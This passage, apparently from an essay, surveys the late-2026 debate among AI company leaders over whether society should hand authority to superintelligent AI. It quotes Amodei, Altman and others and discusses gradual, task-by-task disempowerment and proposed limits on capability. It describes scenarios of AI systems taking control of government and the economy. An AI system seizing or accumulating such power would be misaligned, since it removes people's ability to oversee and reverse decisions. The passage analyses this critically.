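Barnett replies that the law already protects each person from the rest of society, and thinks it could protect people from machines in the same way. Another commenter asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. The animals plainly couldn't have. People can at least write laws before machines become stronger than them, but somebody would still have to be willing and able to enforce those laws.

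### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies began arguing publicly about handing power to machines in the autumn of 2026. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, criticised what he called the "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take more and more control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

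In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture, Ball warns that competition could push owners to let machines run their companies, and that the market may eventually serve machines as much as people. Teslo describes meeting an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

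Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills (2026) reported on November 25 in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted past remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems decided how to distribute resources among people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if they made them less well than AI would.

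Other AI leaders had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Altman called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future.

Amodei replied on the day the Axios article appeared. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called governance by AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have long claimed it produces better decisions than democracy, but that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if that is true. This argument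 is also a reply to Davidson, who judges a handover mainly by the quality of the decisions.

Amodei had a more mixed view of automating tasks. He thought it would save many lives, but that society might want to slow or stop it where it destroyed jobs too quickly. He also wanted caution about using AI for alignment research or to build new AI systems without meaningful human supervision. He expected people to keep doing some things because they enjoyed them, even if machines could do them better.

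His distinction works well for a self-driving car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can get out. It is harder to apply to a benefits office. An AI system that checks one person's application is completing a task. If AI systems check every application, write the rules and advise the minister on how to change them, they do much of the work of government. Officials could hand over power one task at a time, without ever making a single decision to do so. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two questions.

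The future economy described in Amodei's 2024 essay would also be a difficult case. Machines could decide how to distribute a country's income, but doing so is one of the main things governments do. Whether people had lost power would depend a great deal on whether voters could set the rules and reverse the results.

Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's post consistent with his earlier public statements, but thinks neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. The only alternative he knows of that is better than a handover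 is not building such systems.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) raises a more basic objection to Amodei's appeal to democracy. A democratic process would start by asking people whether they wanted such powerful AI at all, but the companies are already building it. When Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it uses to train Claude, its AI system, the company decided what to ask and how to use the answers.

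On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limit as a way to preserve people's freedom and humanity's control over its future. The limit could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable.

Such a limit might help people understand and correct the most powerful systems, which would make a permanent loss of control less likely. It would help the warehouse packer much less, because a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to pack boxes more cheaply than she does. She could lose her wages and leverage long before any AI system reached the limit.
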